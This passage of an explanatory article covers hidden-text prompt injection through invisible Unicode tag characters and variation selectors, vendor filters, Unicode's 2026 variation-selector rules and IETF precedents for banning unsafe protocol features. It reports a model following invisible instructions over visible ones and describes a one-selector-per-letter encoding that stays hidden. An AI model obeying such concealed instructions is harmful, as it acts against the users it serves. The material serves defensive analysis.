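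The trick probably did little against Microsoft's filters. More than 99% of the messages triggered checks that didn't depend on the tag characters, such as the reputation of the sender. The senders used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system produces the same result with or without invisible characters. That is only partly reassuring, since the campaign sent more than a million messages on a typical weekday in its early weeks, apparently nearly all through that service.

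The GlassWorm malware didn't need a language model either, because its own visible code decoded the hidden part. A filter that protects only the input to an AI assistant would stop neither GlassWorm nor the loan messages.

### How companies have responded

After the Copilot repair, Microsoft recommended removing tag characters and other invisible characters from email before a filter checks for suspicious words and before an AI assistant reads the message. It also treats tag characters outside flag emoji as a warning sign, because ordinary email hardly ever contains them.

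Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives developers sample code that strips the characters. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* also suggests settings for AWS's Guardrails product, which blocks a message containing tag characters but can't remove them. AWS recommends further defences because filtering one set of characters doesn't stop other attacks.

OpenAI appears to remove tag characters before its newer models receive them. Aiersilan and colleagues inferred this because the GPT-5 models didn't react to the characters, and independent audits of ChatGPT reached the same conclusion. In their August test, Claude Opus 5 told the user that the message contained hidden instructions, summarised them and didn't act on them. Unlike silent removal, this lets the user know that somebody has tampered with the text, but it depends on the model making the right decision every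 time, which a filter doesn't.

Google, by contrast, doesn't regard hidden tag characters as a security issue and has no plans to remove them for Gemini, according to Aiersilan and colleagues. The GitHub study partly supports this view, since attackers there had an easier way to hide text. But a basic filter takes only a few lines of code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed an invisible instruction over a visible one in every trial. Users can't correct a model's behaviour with clear instructions if the model prioritises text they can't see.

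The same email may be harmless in one assistant and risky in another, and its recipient has no easy way to tell which. A common rule from the Unicode Consortium could reduce this variation, but it would be hard to write one that covers every invisible character.

### What a filter breaks

AWS warns that stripping tag characters turns some flag emoji into plain black flags, and considers this acceptable for most businesses. Microsoft's first search for hidden text kept reporting legitimate messages that contained these flags (England, Scotland and Wales) until its engineers excluded them.

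Microsoft and Aiersilan and colleagues both still describe the tag block as deprecated or largely deprecated, although 96 of its 97 characters are not. A developer who believes that description may see no reason to keep any of them. But the Consortium's emoji standard defines how a valid flag sequence that uses tag characters begins and ends, and it lists only three such flags for general use. Software could fairly easily keep those three sequences and delete every other tag character.

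Even a simple filter is easy to get wrong. Whistler and Adams wrote in 1999 that "trivial algorithms" could identify tag characters, but the first example in their RFC joins two conditions with "or" where it needs "and", so it matches every character. AWS found a subtler flaw in a filter often recommended for Java. Java stores each tag character in two halves, and deleting one character can bring two unpaired halves together to form another. AWS's replacement repeats the deletion until nothing changes and discards unpaired halves. But the published code checks for these halves using only the last 16 bits of each character's number, so it would also delete all of Sutton SignWriting, a script for sign languages, and some rare Chinese characters. A tested filter from the Consortium would save developers from repeating such mistakes.

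Other invisible characters have many more legitimate uses. The Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* lists joiners, direction marks, soft hyphens, invisible mathematical operators, Korean fillers, and variation selectors among the default ignorable characters. Graves warns that removing every zero-width character would break Indic text and emoji that use joiners. A family emoji can consist of several people linked by joiners, and without them it appears as separate faces. Persian writers use a non-joiner to keep parts of a word from connecting, and removing it changes the spelling.

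The harm also depends on what the software does with the text. If an assistant only summarises a Persian letter, a missing non-joiner may not matter, because the original is unchanged. If it corrects the letter and returns it, the user gets back new mistakes.

Projects also rely on hidden text that doesn't use invisible Unicode characters, such as HTML comments. Two thirds of the hidden text that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub was notes that projects had written to coordinate their own agents. Removing all HTML comments stopped every replayed attack, but it would also remove these notes. Anyone who can comment on a project can forge such a note, so projects have reason to find a safer way to coordinate their agents even if HTML comments are not removed.

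A filter for joiners and variation selectors has to check where each character appears, because a joiner that is useful between two parts of an emoji may do nothing directly after another joining control. In its early text on default ignorable characters, the Consortium suggested that a "Show Hidden" mode could reveal such "misplaced" characters, but it left the decision to each developer.

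## Unicode's 2026 change to the conformance rules for variation selectors

In 2026, the Unicode Consortium turned part of that suggestion into a rule, starting with variation selectors, the invisible characters that specify a particular form of the character before them. The committee acted because another standards body had found a well-meant but unauthorised use for them.

### A provenance record in invisible characters

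The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) sets standards for recording where a photograph, video or document came from. Software attaches this record, called a manifest, to a file as a block of binary data. A JPEG or PDF has room for one, but plain text contains only characters. C2PA wanted the manifest to stay with the text when someone copies and pastes it, without cluttering what the reader sees.

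Unicode has 256 variation selectors, and a byte has 256 possible values, so C2PA gave each value its own selector. The first selector represents 0, so a letter C in the record, stored as 67, becomes the 68th selector. To check the record, a program converts the selectors back into bytes. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) quotes C2PA as saying that it chose selectors because they are "specifically designed to be visually non-rendering" but are still valid Unicode characters.

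A 10,000-byte manifest in which every byte value is equally common becomes 10,000 invisible characters. In UTF-8, the first 16 selectors take three bytes each and the other 240 take four. About 625 of the characters come from the first group and 9,375 from the second, so the encoded manifest takes up 625 × 3 + 9,375 × 4 = 39,375 bytes, almost four times its original size. If it were embedded in a 500-word email, which has about 3,000 characters, the recipient would see less than a quarter of the characters in the message. A language model that splits rare characters into bytes might use tens of thousands of tokens on the invisible ones.

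Constable and Hadley suspected European law was making the matter urgent. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. Regulators might expect a mark even in a .txt file, though people who work on Unicode might assume that the requirement for text applies to formats such as PDF and HTML, which have a place for extra data.

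### Why C2PA could think its scheme conformed

Variation selectors only specify which form of a character to display. Some Mongolian letters and Chinese characters have several shapes, and a writer occasionally needs a specific one in plain text, where there is no font menu. A selector can also turn a plain # into its emoji version. The Unicode Consortium keeps three lists of approved pairs of one character and one selector: standardised pairs, emoji pairs and a registry for Chinese characters and similar scripts. Version 17.0 of the standard, current at the start of 2026, allowed conformant software to use only the pairs on those lists and stated that selectors were not a general way to extend Unicode.

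None of the lists include C2PA's long runs of variation selectors. But the same section of the standard also included guidance to developers that a selector their software doesn't support "should be invisible and ignored", which is what C2PA needed. Most of the section was about how text looks, which C2PA did not want to change. The section also defined a variation sequence as two characters but did not specify what software should do with a third.

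Constable and Hadley concluded that the scheme did not conform, because another part of the standard makes the section's rules normative. They conceded that the section itself "does not explicitly mention conformance". The section does mention it once, in the sentence about the three lists, but a reader could easily miss that sentence's importance.

In 2013, developers disagreed about how software should display extra variation selectors in a row, a question the standard still hadn't settled thirteen years later. Behdad Esfahbod thought they should become visible, because "even a box is better than silently not showing them". He was writing on the mailing list for HarfBuzz, a library that programs use to turn characters into shapes on a screen. Kew (2013) replied in *Better handling variation selectors* that software should hide them by default, since they are default ignorable.

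### The January meeting

At its previous meeting, the committee had discussed a proposal similar to C2PA's, for two new control characters that would declare AI involvement in a text. Its experts on scripts considered this a job for markup and warned that invisible controls can break searches and the joining of letters. They pointed to language tags as an earlier attempt that Unicode had deprecated. The committee asked for a public explanation of these problems. Constable and Hadley admitted that C2PA would probably not have found this answer adequate, because its design puts the record where it is unlikely to disturb searches or joined letters.

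The committee took up their paper on 21 January 2026. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026) record a long discussion of fragility, security and conformance. Participants observed that text with embedded metadata is inherently structured data, and that the standard's wording on plain text and conformance was deficient. According to Markus Scherer, who presents the reports of the committee's properties and algorithms group, a C2PA representative at the meeting believed the scheme conformed to the standard. The committee asked Roozbeh Pournader to clarify which uses of variation selectors do not conform, and Asmus Freytag to clarify how plain text differs from text that serves as the source of a structured document.

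The committee also recommended a formal liaison with C2PA, with Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe as liaison officer, though the final decision lay with the Consortium's officers. Adobe and Microsoft are founders of C2PA, and both vote on the Unicode committee. Constable works for Microsoft and Hadley for Adobe, yet they wrote that the scheme had only recently come to their attention. Shared membership evidently did not ensure that anyone asked the Unicode experts before C2PA published its design, whereas a liaison officer would be responsible for asking them.

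### The March proposal

On 16 March, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, put forward definitions that would leave less room for interpretation. They asked the committee to approve the definitions and the intended rules, and left the final wording to its editors. The main terms were:

- **Variation base:** a letter, number, punctuation mark, symbol, space or similar character that can take a selector. It cannot itself be a selector. It must also stay in place and remain a single, separate character when software normalises text, which means converting different ways of storing the same text into one form.
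- **Variation sequence:** one variation base followed by one variation selector.
- **Assigned variation sequence:** a variation sequence on one of the Consortium's three lists.

The condition about normalisation prevents a selector from becoming attached to the wrong character. For example, a computer can store é as one character or as an e followed by an accent. If a selector followed the single-character é, normalisation could split the é and leave the selector after the accent. So é cannot be a variation base, although a plain e can.

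If a variation sequence is not on any list, software should show the base character as usual and hide the selector. The Consortium might assign a meaning to the pair later, and older programs would then still show readable text. But if a selector is not part of any variation sequence, it is "misplaced", and software should show the missing-character symbol, usually a box.

The proposal gives three examples, in which VS1 and VS2 are the first two variation selectors:

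1. A carriage return followed by VS1. A carriage return is a control code that ends a line, so it cannot be a variation base. VS1 is misplaced.
2. VS1 followed by the letter A. A selector applies to the character before it, and here there is none. VS1 is misplaced.
3. The letter A followed by VS2 and then VS1. A and VS2 form a variation sequence, whether or not any list contains it. VS1 comes after another selector, which cannot be a base, so VS1 is misplaced.

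C2PA's runs resemble the third example. If 10,000 selectors follow a letter, only the first belongs to a variation sequence, and the other 9,999 are misplaced. Software that followed the proposal would display those 9,999 as boxes, so hardly anyone would send such a message.

However, someone could get around the display rule by putting a single selector after each visible letter. Every pair would be a properly formed sequence with no assigned meaning, so all the selectors would stay hidden. A 10,000-byte manifest would need at least 10,000 visible characters, more than most emails contain, but an attacker's 200-letter instruction would fit in a paragraph.

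Freytag and colleagues also wanted to extend the idea of a misplaced character to every default ignorable character. A tag character would be misplaced outside a valid emoji sequence, and a Korean filler would be misplaced without a Korean letter next to it. Similar rules would cover invisible characters used in musical notation and shorthand. An invisible character that repeated the one before it would almost always be misplaced, except in a sequence of tag characters. Deprecated and unassigned invisible characters would be misplaced everywhere.

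The reason for the change was security. According to the proposal, misplaced characters can hide information and can be used in "spoofing or cross-prompt injection attacks". Cross-prompt injection is prompt injection through third-party content. Under the proposed rule, a sentence hidden in tag characters would appear as a row of boxes, giving some warning to a person about to paste it into a chatbot.

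Even so, this part of the proposal was weaker than its title suggests, because it said that conformant software "should" flag misplaced characters. In the Unicode Consortium's account of standards language, "should" marks a non-binding recommendation, so a program that kept hiding stray tag characters could still have claimed conformance.

### What the committee adopted in April

The committee discussed a revised version on 22 April. According to the Unicode Consortium's minutes, it adopted formal definitions of variation selectors, bases and sequences, including the different types of sequence. It also called for new guidance on the abuse of default ignorable characters, particularly variation selectors. The decision did not include the general definition of a misplaced default ignorable character that the March paper had proposed. The accompanying instruction to the editor mentioned new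 behaviour only for misplaced variation selectors, whereas the March version had covered all default ignorable characters.

Mark Davis, a co-founder of the Consortium who represented Google at the meeting, thought the standard should recommend more strongly that software make misplaced selectors visible. He also wanted the committee to consider further recommendations on tag characters. Constable replied that the discussion had begun with an attempt to store metadata in variation selectors and a misunderstanding about whether this conformed to the standard. He considered the wider security problem with misplaced invisible characters a separate issue. Davis called that issue highly important, and Constable agreed but said it was also more complicated.

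Scherer's account of the earlier drafts supports Constable on the last point. The drafts were broader and used stronger, more specific language, but the working group couldn't agree on them because many problematic edge cases came up. The minutes don't list these cases, though the committee's papers contain several likely ones. One public comment complained that the March proposal was too restrictive about the invisible controls for shorthand. The proposal also called for criteria that were "clear-cut and easily testable", which is hard to reconcile with a rule that a repeated character is "almost always" misplaced.

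The rule on unassigned characters could have led programs to show new invisible characters as boxes. A program that showed a box for every unassigned character in the ranges reserved for future invisible characters would keep showing one after a character was assigned there, until its developers updated it. Freytag and colleagues had avoided this problem for new variation sequences but not for new invisible characters.

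Joiners are even harder to handle, and at a later meeting Pournader pointed out that the standard already had three different sets of rules for them. The March proposal would have caught a joiner that repeated the one before it, but it had no general test for a single joiner in a pointless position. Graves had tested language models on a binary code made from two invisible characters. Under the proposal, that code would have produced boxes only where the same digit occurred twice in a row, and an attacker could avoid them by designing a code with no repeats.

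The definitions that the committee adopted also raised questions. Constable observed that the committee never "assigns" the pairs for Chinese characters, which enter their list by registration. Pournader asked whether the Mongolian pairs counted as standardised. Ken Whistler answered that they did under the definitions, but that the committee could revise the definitions to match what software does.

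Constable's argument is convincing for a single rule covering every invisible character, but less so for tag characters, whose only approved use is currently in emoji. The test for a misplaced tag character is therefore fairly simple, and the committee could have adopted it without settling the rules for joiners or shorthand. Instead, it postponed all of these together and left out tag characters, the ones best known for hiding instructions to language models.

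### The July decision and Unicode 18.0

By the summer, C2PA's legal argument had weakened. The Unicode Consortium's *Draft Minutes of UTC Meeting 188* (2026) record Constable's report on the EU AI Office's code of practice for the AI Act. He said that, according to the code, plain text cannot hold embedded metadata, and free-form text above a minimum length must instead carry a watermark in its visible characters. His example was SynthID-Text, a Google method that leaves a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Pournader reported that some users of C2PA's specifications still wanted to mark plain text for their own reasons.

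Constable also noted that a cautious developer may strip marks from plain text as a security risk, because some marking methods can also hide attacks on language models. C2PA already accepts in its specifications that provenance records can be removed. An AI assistant's developer who strips every run of selectors destroys the genuine records too. Making an exception for C2PA would require checking whether each run really is a record, and would give attackers a reason to make their text look like one.

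The committee decided to add explicit notes stating that software does not conform if it interprets misplaced variation selectors, or variation sequences with no assigned meaning, in any way the standard doesn't allow. The part about sequences with no assigned meaning covers the loophole in the March display rule. A message with one selector after each letter remains invisible, but developers of a program that decodes it can no longer claim that the standard permits this.

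Scherer told the meeting that the Consortium also planned more text on tag characters and on default ignorable characters in general. The July decision did not address Davis's concern, which was still on the agenda. Constable also took the matter to the chair of the international committee on character encoding because he worried that other standards might adopt the same misuse of selectors. The chair agreed to raise the issue with related committees.

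The committee assigned both the April definitions and the July notes to version 18.0 of *The Unicode Standard*, which the Unicode Consortium (2026) published on 16 September, eight months after Constable and Hadley's paper. UTS #55 had come 22 months after Trojan Source. The committee could move faster this time because it was revising an existing document with a release already due, and because it had postponed the hardest part.

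### C2PA's next version and a visible alternative

Constable and Hadley examined version 2.3 of the C2PA specification. Version 2.4 still uses invisible variation selectors to attach manifests to unstructured text, according to the documentation for a software library, *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. The documentation also lists an HTML element for web pages and, for structured files such as program code, a block of ordinary characters inside a comment or at the top of the file.

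Such a block is easy to recognise for anyone who opens the file. In the examples for another library, *c2pa-structured-text*, it starts with the words "BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST" and ends with a matching line. But in Markdown, a format for simple web text, the block can go inside an HTML comment, which is visible in the source but not on the displayed page.

A visible block could work for plain text too. *Content Binding* (Condrey, 2026), an Internet-Draft from April, proposes placing the record after the text, between clear markers. The text before the block stays unchanged, byte for byte, and must make sense on its own, so a program that doesn't understand the record can ignore it. Signed email has used this pattern for decades. *Content Binding* rejects invisible characters because their structure is indistinguishable from that of attacks such as Trojan Source and GlassWorm, and cites the Unicode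 committee's concerns about conformance.

The main drawback of a visible manifest is its appearance. In base64, a common way to write binary data as ordinary characters, a 10,000-byte manifest takes up about 13,300 characters. This is about a third as many bytes as the invisible version, but it would fill more than 200 lines at the end of an email. Many people would delete it, but they would at least know it had been there, which recipients of an invisible manifest might never learn.

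The draft has no official standing. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and this was an individual proposal, not the work of an IETF group. That version was due to expire on 12 October 2026. It matters to the Unicode dispute because it shows that C2PA's goal doesn't require hidden characters, as does C2PA's own method for structured files.

### What a rule can do about attackers

The new rule affects honest developers, since people who hide malware in variation selectors have no interest in conforming to Unicode. Its main security benefit is that it keeps legitimate text free of long runs of invisible characters, so a filter can remove such runs or warn the user with little risk of harm. If C2PA's method became common, ordinary AI-generated messages could each contain thousands of selectors, and a filter that treated long runs as suspicious would constantly raise false alarms.

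The rule also creates a conflict for developers who want to follow both Unicode and C2PA. A program that reads C2PA manifests from variation selectors cannot claim that this feature conforms to Unicode 18.0. Its developer could instead claim conformance to version 17.0, where the wording was less clear, or make no claim, and the Consortium cannot stop either. But a customer or another standards body that objects to the feature can now cite a specific rule, and C2PA can no longer rely on the old ambiguity.

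Visible boxes would help people once developers of text libraries and fonts adopt the new behaviour. They would not protect a language model, so an AI assistant still needs a filter.

The new definitions make that filter easier to write. A cautious version would keep a selector only when it directly follows a variation base, which removes all but the first selector in a long run. A stricter version would keep only the pairs on the Consortium's three lists. It would also block messages encoded with one selector after each letter, except for any pairs that happen to be on a list. The stricter filter would need an update whenever the Consortium approved new pairs, but a late update would do little harm, since a reader might only see the usual shape of a character instead of the variant the writer wanted.

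## How the IETF deprecates and prohibits unsafe protocol features

The Unicode Consortium's 2026 rule prohibited a use that the Consortium had never meant to allow. The IETF has sometimes gone further and prohibited features that its own specifications defined and that developers had implemented as instructed. It does this by publishing a new RFC, which has taken from months to years after an attack became public.

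### A routing header that multiplied traffic

Internet routers normally forward each packet of data based only on its destination address. *RFC 5095 : Deprecation of Type 0 Routing Headers in IPv6* (Bortzmeyer, 2008) describes an alternative called source routing, in which the sender adds instructions that force the packet along a particular path. In IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, these instructions went in the type 0 routing header (RH0), which listed addresses the packet had to pass through.

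A sender could list the same address more than once, so an attacker could choose two distant machines, A and B, and send a packet with the list A, B, A, B and so on. Each machine would follow the specification and pass the packet back to the other until the list ran out. *Deprecation of Type 0 Routing Headers in IPv6* (Abley, Savola and Neville-Neil, 2007) cites a demonstration with 88-fold amplification. At that rate, an attacker sending one megabit per second could put 88 megabits per second on the path between A and B and slow down other traffic on it. The older IPv4 has a similar option, but with room for far fewer addresses.

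Engineers identified possible problems with RH0 in 2001. The designers of Mobile IPv6, which keeps a phone or laptop reachable as it moves between networks, responded by switching to a separate type 2 header, but RH0 stayed in the standard. Vishwas Manral described the amplification attack in 2006, but the IETF acted only after Philippe Biondi and Arnaud Ebalard presented it at the CanSecWest security conference in April 2007 and drew wide publicity.

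Under the rule published that December, a machine that receives a packet with RH0 MUST NOT follow the list. If the packet still has addresses to visit, the machine discards it and returns an error; otherwise, it ignores the header and processes the rest of the packet. Abley and colleagues acknowledged that the rule also ended harmless uses of RH0, and suggested that future routing headers could serve them.

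They also specified that firewalls MUST NOT block every packet with a routing header, because widespread blocking would make Mobile IPv6 unusable. If even a small percentage of firewalls did so by default, nobody could in practice introduce new types of routing header. Deleting every tag character to stop hidden instructions is a similar mistake on a smaller scale, because it also breaks the Welsh flag emoji.

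### From a draft to a published rule

Anyone can start the process of forbidding a feature. Salz and Bradner (2026), in *The Internet Standards Process*, a draft rewrite of the IETF's rules, set out the same basic steps for retiring a standard as for creating one. The RH0 case went through them in seven months:

1. **An individual writes an Internet-Draft.** Abley (2007) posted a first version on 7 May, a few weeks after the conference talk.
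2. **A working group takes it over and revises it.** The last revision by Neville-Neil, Savola and Abley (2007) is dated 28 June.
3. **The whole IETF gets a last call for comments.** The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which is the IETF's technical leadership, must allow at least two weeks for a working group's document and four for anyone else's.
4. **The IESG decides.** The IESG's *Protocol Action* (2007) announced its approval on 8 October.
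5. **The RFC Editor publishes the document.** The RFC Editor's *RFC 5095 on Deprecation of Type 0 Routing Headers in IPv6* (2007) is dated 12 December.

A draft must also be public for at least two weeks before anyone can recommend it for approval. The formal waiting periods for a working group's document add up to about a month, and the rest of the time goes to revising, reaching agreement and editing. Objectors have two months to appeal a decision, first to the IESG and then to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), another of the IETF's leadership bodies. Salz and Bradner set no deadline for settling an appeal because they consider genuine agreement more important than speed.

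Implementers can disable an unsafe feature without waiting for the IETF. On 26 April 2007, before Abley had posted his draft, developers of the FreeBSD operating system issued a patch that turned off RH0.

### Historic, deprecated and MUST NOT

The IETF has several easily confused labels for things it wants people to stop using. According to the IESG (2014), a document is obsolete when a newer version replaces it, even if the technology is still current. RFC 821, for example, described how mail servers exchange email. Two successive documents have replaced it, but mail servers still use the protocol. A document is Historic when the IETF no longer recommends the technology it describes. Applying this label requires a last call and a decision by the IESG. Since 2014, the IETF has linked each newly Historic document to an explanation of the change, because readers previously had no direct way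 to find one.

The distinction is less clear in practice. The IETF's *RFCs and the "Historical" Category*, an expired draft, says the category has "never been precisely defined except in various oral traditions" and that this led to inconsistent decisions. Salz and Bradner keep an older definition, under which any superseded specification counts as Historic. When the IESG proposed in December 2024 to give four old RFCs that label, Carpenter (2024), in *Last Call*, objected that it would confuse people unless every other obsoleted standard, of which he counted 663, got it too. A developer therefore can't assume that a specification is current just because it isn't marked Historic.

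"Deprecated" has a clearer meaning in the IETF's registries, the public lists of numbers and names that protocols use. *IANA Considerations Section in RFCs* (2026) defines a deprecated entry as one whose use is not recommended, and an obsolete entry as one no longer in use. Both stay in the registry, and their numbers are normally not reassigned until all other available numbers have run out. *IANA Registry Updates for TLS and DTLS* (Salowey and Turner, 2025) added a "D" for "discouraged" to some of the registries for Internet encryption.

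None of these labels makes existing software non-conformant, so programs could keep passing language tags through after the IETF made them Historic. A MUST NOT is stronger, because software that still uses the feature no longer conforms. A document's title is a poor guide to which kind of decision it contains. "Deprecation of Type 0 Routing Headers in IPv6" and the later "Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0" both use MUST NOT.

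### RC4

Secure connections between browsers and websites normally use Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts the data sent between them. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the browser lists the encryption methods it supports and the server chooses one. For years many servers chose RC4, a cipher that generates a stream of seemingly random bytes and combines them with the message. RC4 was fast, and it wasn't vulnerable to a 2011 attack on the main alternative in TLS 1.0.

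The bytes RC4 generates to encrypt data aren't random enough. Some values turn up too often in certain positions, so an attacker who sees the same secret encrypted many times can recover it statistically. A login cookie is a good target because a browser sends it with every request. Researchers had published weaknesses in RC4 by 2001. *Prohibiting RC4 Cipher Suites* (Popov, 2015) cites a July 2013 attack that needed either 2²⁶ sessions (about 67 million) or 13 × 2³⁰ encryptions (about 14 billion), and describes it as on the verge of becoming practical.

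Under RFC 7465, a client MUST NOT offer RC4, a server MUST NOT choose it, and a server MUST end the handshake if a client offers only RC4. Either side can therefore keep RC4 out of a connection on its own. For example, a browser that follows the RFC never uses RC4, even with an old server that prefers it. RH0 was harder to eliminate because an attacker could search the whole Internet for two machines that still accepted it.

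The IETF published the rule in February 2015, 19 months after the date Popov gives for the attack. Fifteen of those months had passed by 1 October 2014, when Popov (2014) revised the working group's draft.

Some developers responded quickly. Shibboleth's *consider not permitting RC4 on back channel queries* (2015) records a request, made a week after the new rule was published, to bring the Shibboleth login software into line with it. A developer marked the request as fixed four hours later. Salz (2015), in *RFC 7465 on Prohibiting RC4 Cipher Suites*, forwarded the announcement within hours to developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. He said the rule was one of his reasons for moving RC4 to a lower security category, but that change was for a version that would not come out until the end of the year.

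"On the Security of RC4 in TLS", the 2013 paper that described the attack, reported that RC4 protected about half of all TLS traffic at the time. In September 2015, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla jointly announced that their browsers would drop RC4 in early 2016. Google said that RC4 then accounted for 0.13% of Chrome's secure connections. The two figures measure different things, but that difference alone can't explain such a large fall. Most servers that preferred RC4 also supported another cipher, so their operators only had to change a setting, and their visitors noticed nothing.

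### SSL 3.0 and the early versions of TLS

SSL 3.0 was released in 1996. TLS 1.0 replaced it in 1999, but many programs kept supporting it to work with older software. If a handshake failed, browsers would often try again with an earlier protocol version, in case the server was faulty. An attacker who could interfere with the network could make handshakes fail until the browser and server fell back to SSL 3.0, even though both supported a better version.

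In October 2014, researchers at Google published POODLE, an attack that exploited this fallback. SSL 3.0 encrypts data in fixed-size blocks and fills the last one with padding, most of which the receiver doesn't check. An attacker can replace the padding with a copied block that contains part of a secret. The server accepts the altered message about once in 256 tries, and when it does, the attacker learns one byte of the secret. By making the browser send many requests, the attacker can recover a whole login cookie.

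*Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (RFC 7568; Barnes, Thomson and colleagues, 2015) explains why SSL 3.0 could not be repaired. TLS developers had fixed similar flaws through extensions, which are optional additions to the handshake, but SSL 3.0 doesn't support them. The only widely used alternative to the ciphers vulnerable to the POODLE attack was RC4, which the IETF had just banned. The RFC came out in June 2015, eight months after POODLE was disclosed. It forbids any use of SSL 3.0 and requires software to close the connection if the other side proposes it.

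The draft history of the IETF's *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (2015) shows that the document's intended status changed from Best Current Practice to Proposed Standard on 25 May, when the text was already in its final checks. Browser makers had moved sooner. When the POODLE attack became public, Mozilla found SSL 3.0 in only about 0.3% of Firefox's secure connections, and it turned the protocol off within two months.

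TLS 1.0 and 1.1 lasted longer, partly because no single attack forced a decision. In *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1*, Moriarty and Farrell (2021) note that developers had found ways to block the known attacks, but they worried that future flaws might go unrepaired as libraries dropped the old versions. They also objected to SHA-1, which both versions use to compute a short fingerprint of the handshake so that each side can detect tampering. An attacker could defeat this check with about 2⁷⁷ operations, well below the modern safety margin. Neither version lets the two sides choose a stronger method for their signatures, so the only remedy is a newer version.

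TLS 1.2 replaced TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2008. The IETF later recommended that software SHOULD NOT use the old versions, and Moriarty and Farrell's "Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1" changed this to MUST NOT in March 2021. It also had to amend more than 80 other RFCs that relied on the old versions, on subjects from Internet telephone calls to email. Some of these still described TLS 1.0 as the most widely deployed version and the best choice for compatibility. A feature becomes harder to remove as more specifications depend on it, even if few people use it directly.

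The browser makers had again acted first. On 15 October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that they would disable TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in the first half of 2020. The old versions then accounted for about 1.2% of connections in Firefox, 0.5% in Chrome, less than 1% in Edge and less than 0.36% in Safari. Announcing the change together helped protect each company from losing users. When a bank's website stops working in only one browser, customers blame that browser and switch to another, but a failure in all of them forces the bank to update its server.

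### What made removal possible

| Feature | Early sign of trouble | Attack publicised | Prohibition | Delay after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 routing header | 2001: possible problems identified | April 2007 | RFC 5095, December 2007 | 8 months |
| RC4 in TLS | 2001: weaknesses published | July 2013 | RFC 7465, February 2015 | 19 months |
| SSL 3.0 | 1999: replaced by TLS 1.0 | October 2014 | RFC 7568, June 2015 | 8 months |
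| TLS 1.0 and 1.1 | 2008: replaced by TLS 1.2 | No single attack | RFC 8996, March 2021 | About 13 years after replacement |

The delays look short only when measured from the date an attack became famous. The IETF had known about possible problems with RH0 for six years, and RC4's weaknesses had been public for almost 14. Publicity seems to have prompted the work more than new knowledge did.

In the three encryption cases, servers could switch to another cipher or a newer version of TLS, often by changing their settings. RH0 had a substitute only for its use in Mobile IPv6. Abley and colleagues gave no figures for its other uses but judged the threat serious enough to give them up.

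Few people had a legitimate need for any of these features, even those that were widely used. Although RC4 protected half of the traffic, it was easy to remove because hardly anyone needed that cipher in particular. Tag characters, by contrast, are rare in ordinary text, but three flag emoji require them.

A small number of companies could also make a prohibition effective. Four browser makers controlled most people's access to the web, and two of them, Google and Mozilla, employed three of the four people who wrote RFC 7568. In two of the cases, the browser makers had disabled or nearly disabled the feature before the RFC came out. There, the IETF gave everyone else a reason to follow. Moriarty and Farrell describe deprecation as "additional justification" for developers who want to drop the old versions. An engineer can cite an RFC when the sales department objects to removing a feature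 that some customer still uses.

In an encryption handshake, each side also states which versions it supports and can refuse the connection before sending anything sensitive. A document arrives complete, without any such negotiation, so software that rejects a forbidden character may lose the whole document.

### Accepting malformed input

For decades, Internet engineers followed a rule that discouraged such refusals: "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept." An early version appeared in the Internet Protocol specification of January 1980, right after a statement acknowledging that people might interpret the specification differently. A program that received a slightly wrong message was supposed to try to process it anyway. This helped the early Internet, when specifications were rough and getting systems connected mattered most.

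In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue against the robustness principle. Their first draft was called "postel-was-wrong", after Jon Postel, who edited the 1980 specification that stated the principle. They still want software to survive faulty and hostile input, but they oppose silently accepting unexpected messages or guessing what the sender meant, because such tolerance makes errors permanent.

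Some TLS servers dropped the connection if the browser's opening message ended with an empty extension, although the specification allowed it. These servers were common, so browser developers made their messages end with something else, which left the servers' owners with little reason to fix them. Every new browser then needed the same workaround, which wasn't in the specification. The fallback that the POODLE attack exploited also accommodated faulty servers, and it made everyone's connections less secure.

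Thomson and Schinazi describe two stable outcomes. If most existing programs are strict, a developer who makes a mistake discovers it at once because their program fails to connect. If most are tolerant, the mistake goes unnoticed and later developers have to tolerate it too. They therefore recommend that software reject bad messages with a clear error. They credit one such error, the code for inadequate security in HTTP/2 (a newer version of the web's main protocol), with improving the security of deployed systems.

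People may ignore a MUST in a specification if obeying it would hurt them more than whoever caused the error. Networks use BGP, for example, to tell each other which addresses they can reach. Its specification required a router to reset the whole session after an invalid message, but many operators ignored this and discarded only the affected route. In 2015, the IETF wrote precise rules based on what the operators were already doing.

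The IAB approved the document with "broad but not unanimous" support, because some people doubted that the advice applied in every situation. Thomson and Schinazi accept that some input should be flexible, such as web pages written by non-experts. They also limit their advice to software that its developers can update.

A language model is an extreme case of the tolerance they criticise. It accepts misspelled, incomplete or contradictory text and infers what the writer wanted, which is much of its appeal. The software around it can still be strict, for instance by rejecting a malformed tool request before the model sees it.

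### Systems left behind

The strongest objection to a prohibition is that it strands people whose equipment can't change, while the people who write it face none of the consequences. A hospital may own a scanner that has years of use left but supports only TLS 1.0, and the manufacturer may no longer issue updates. When the hospital upgrades its other computers, they can't connect to the scanner. Its staff may then turn off encryption altogether, which is worse than using TLS 1.0.

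Moriarty and Farrell concede that following their rules will break communication with some old systems, but argue that continuing to support those systems also carries risks. They say operators should weigh these against the risks of updating when deciding how quickly to comply. Although the document is full of MUST NOTs, the IETF is in effect withdrawing its approval immediately while letting operators decide when to remove the features.

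Their reply is convincing for the public web, where support for a few old systems can endanger everyone else. POODLE worked against people with modern browsers because those browsers still accepted SSL 3.0. The reply is less convincing for a scanner on an isolated network, because an attacker would have to get into that network first. The hospital could also put a gateway in front of the scanner that uses TLS 1.2 with the other computers and TLS 1.0 only with the scanner.

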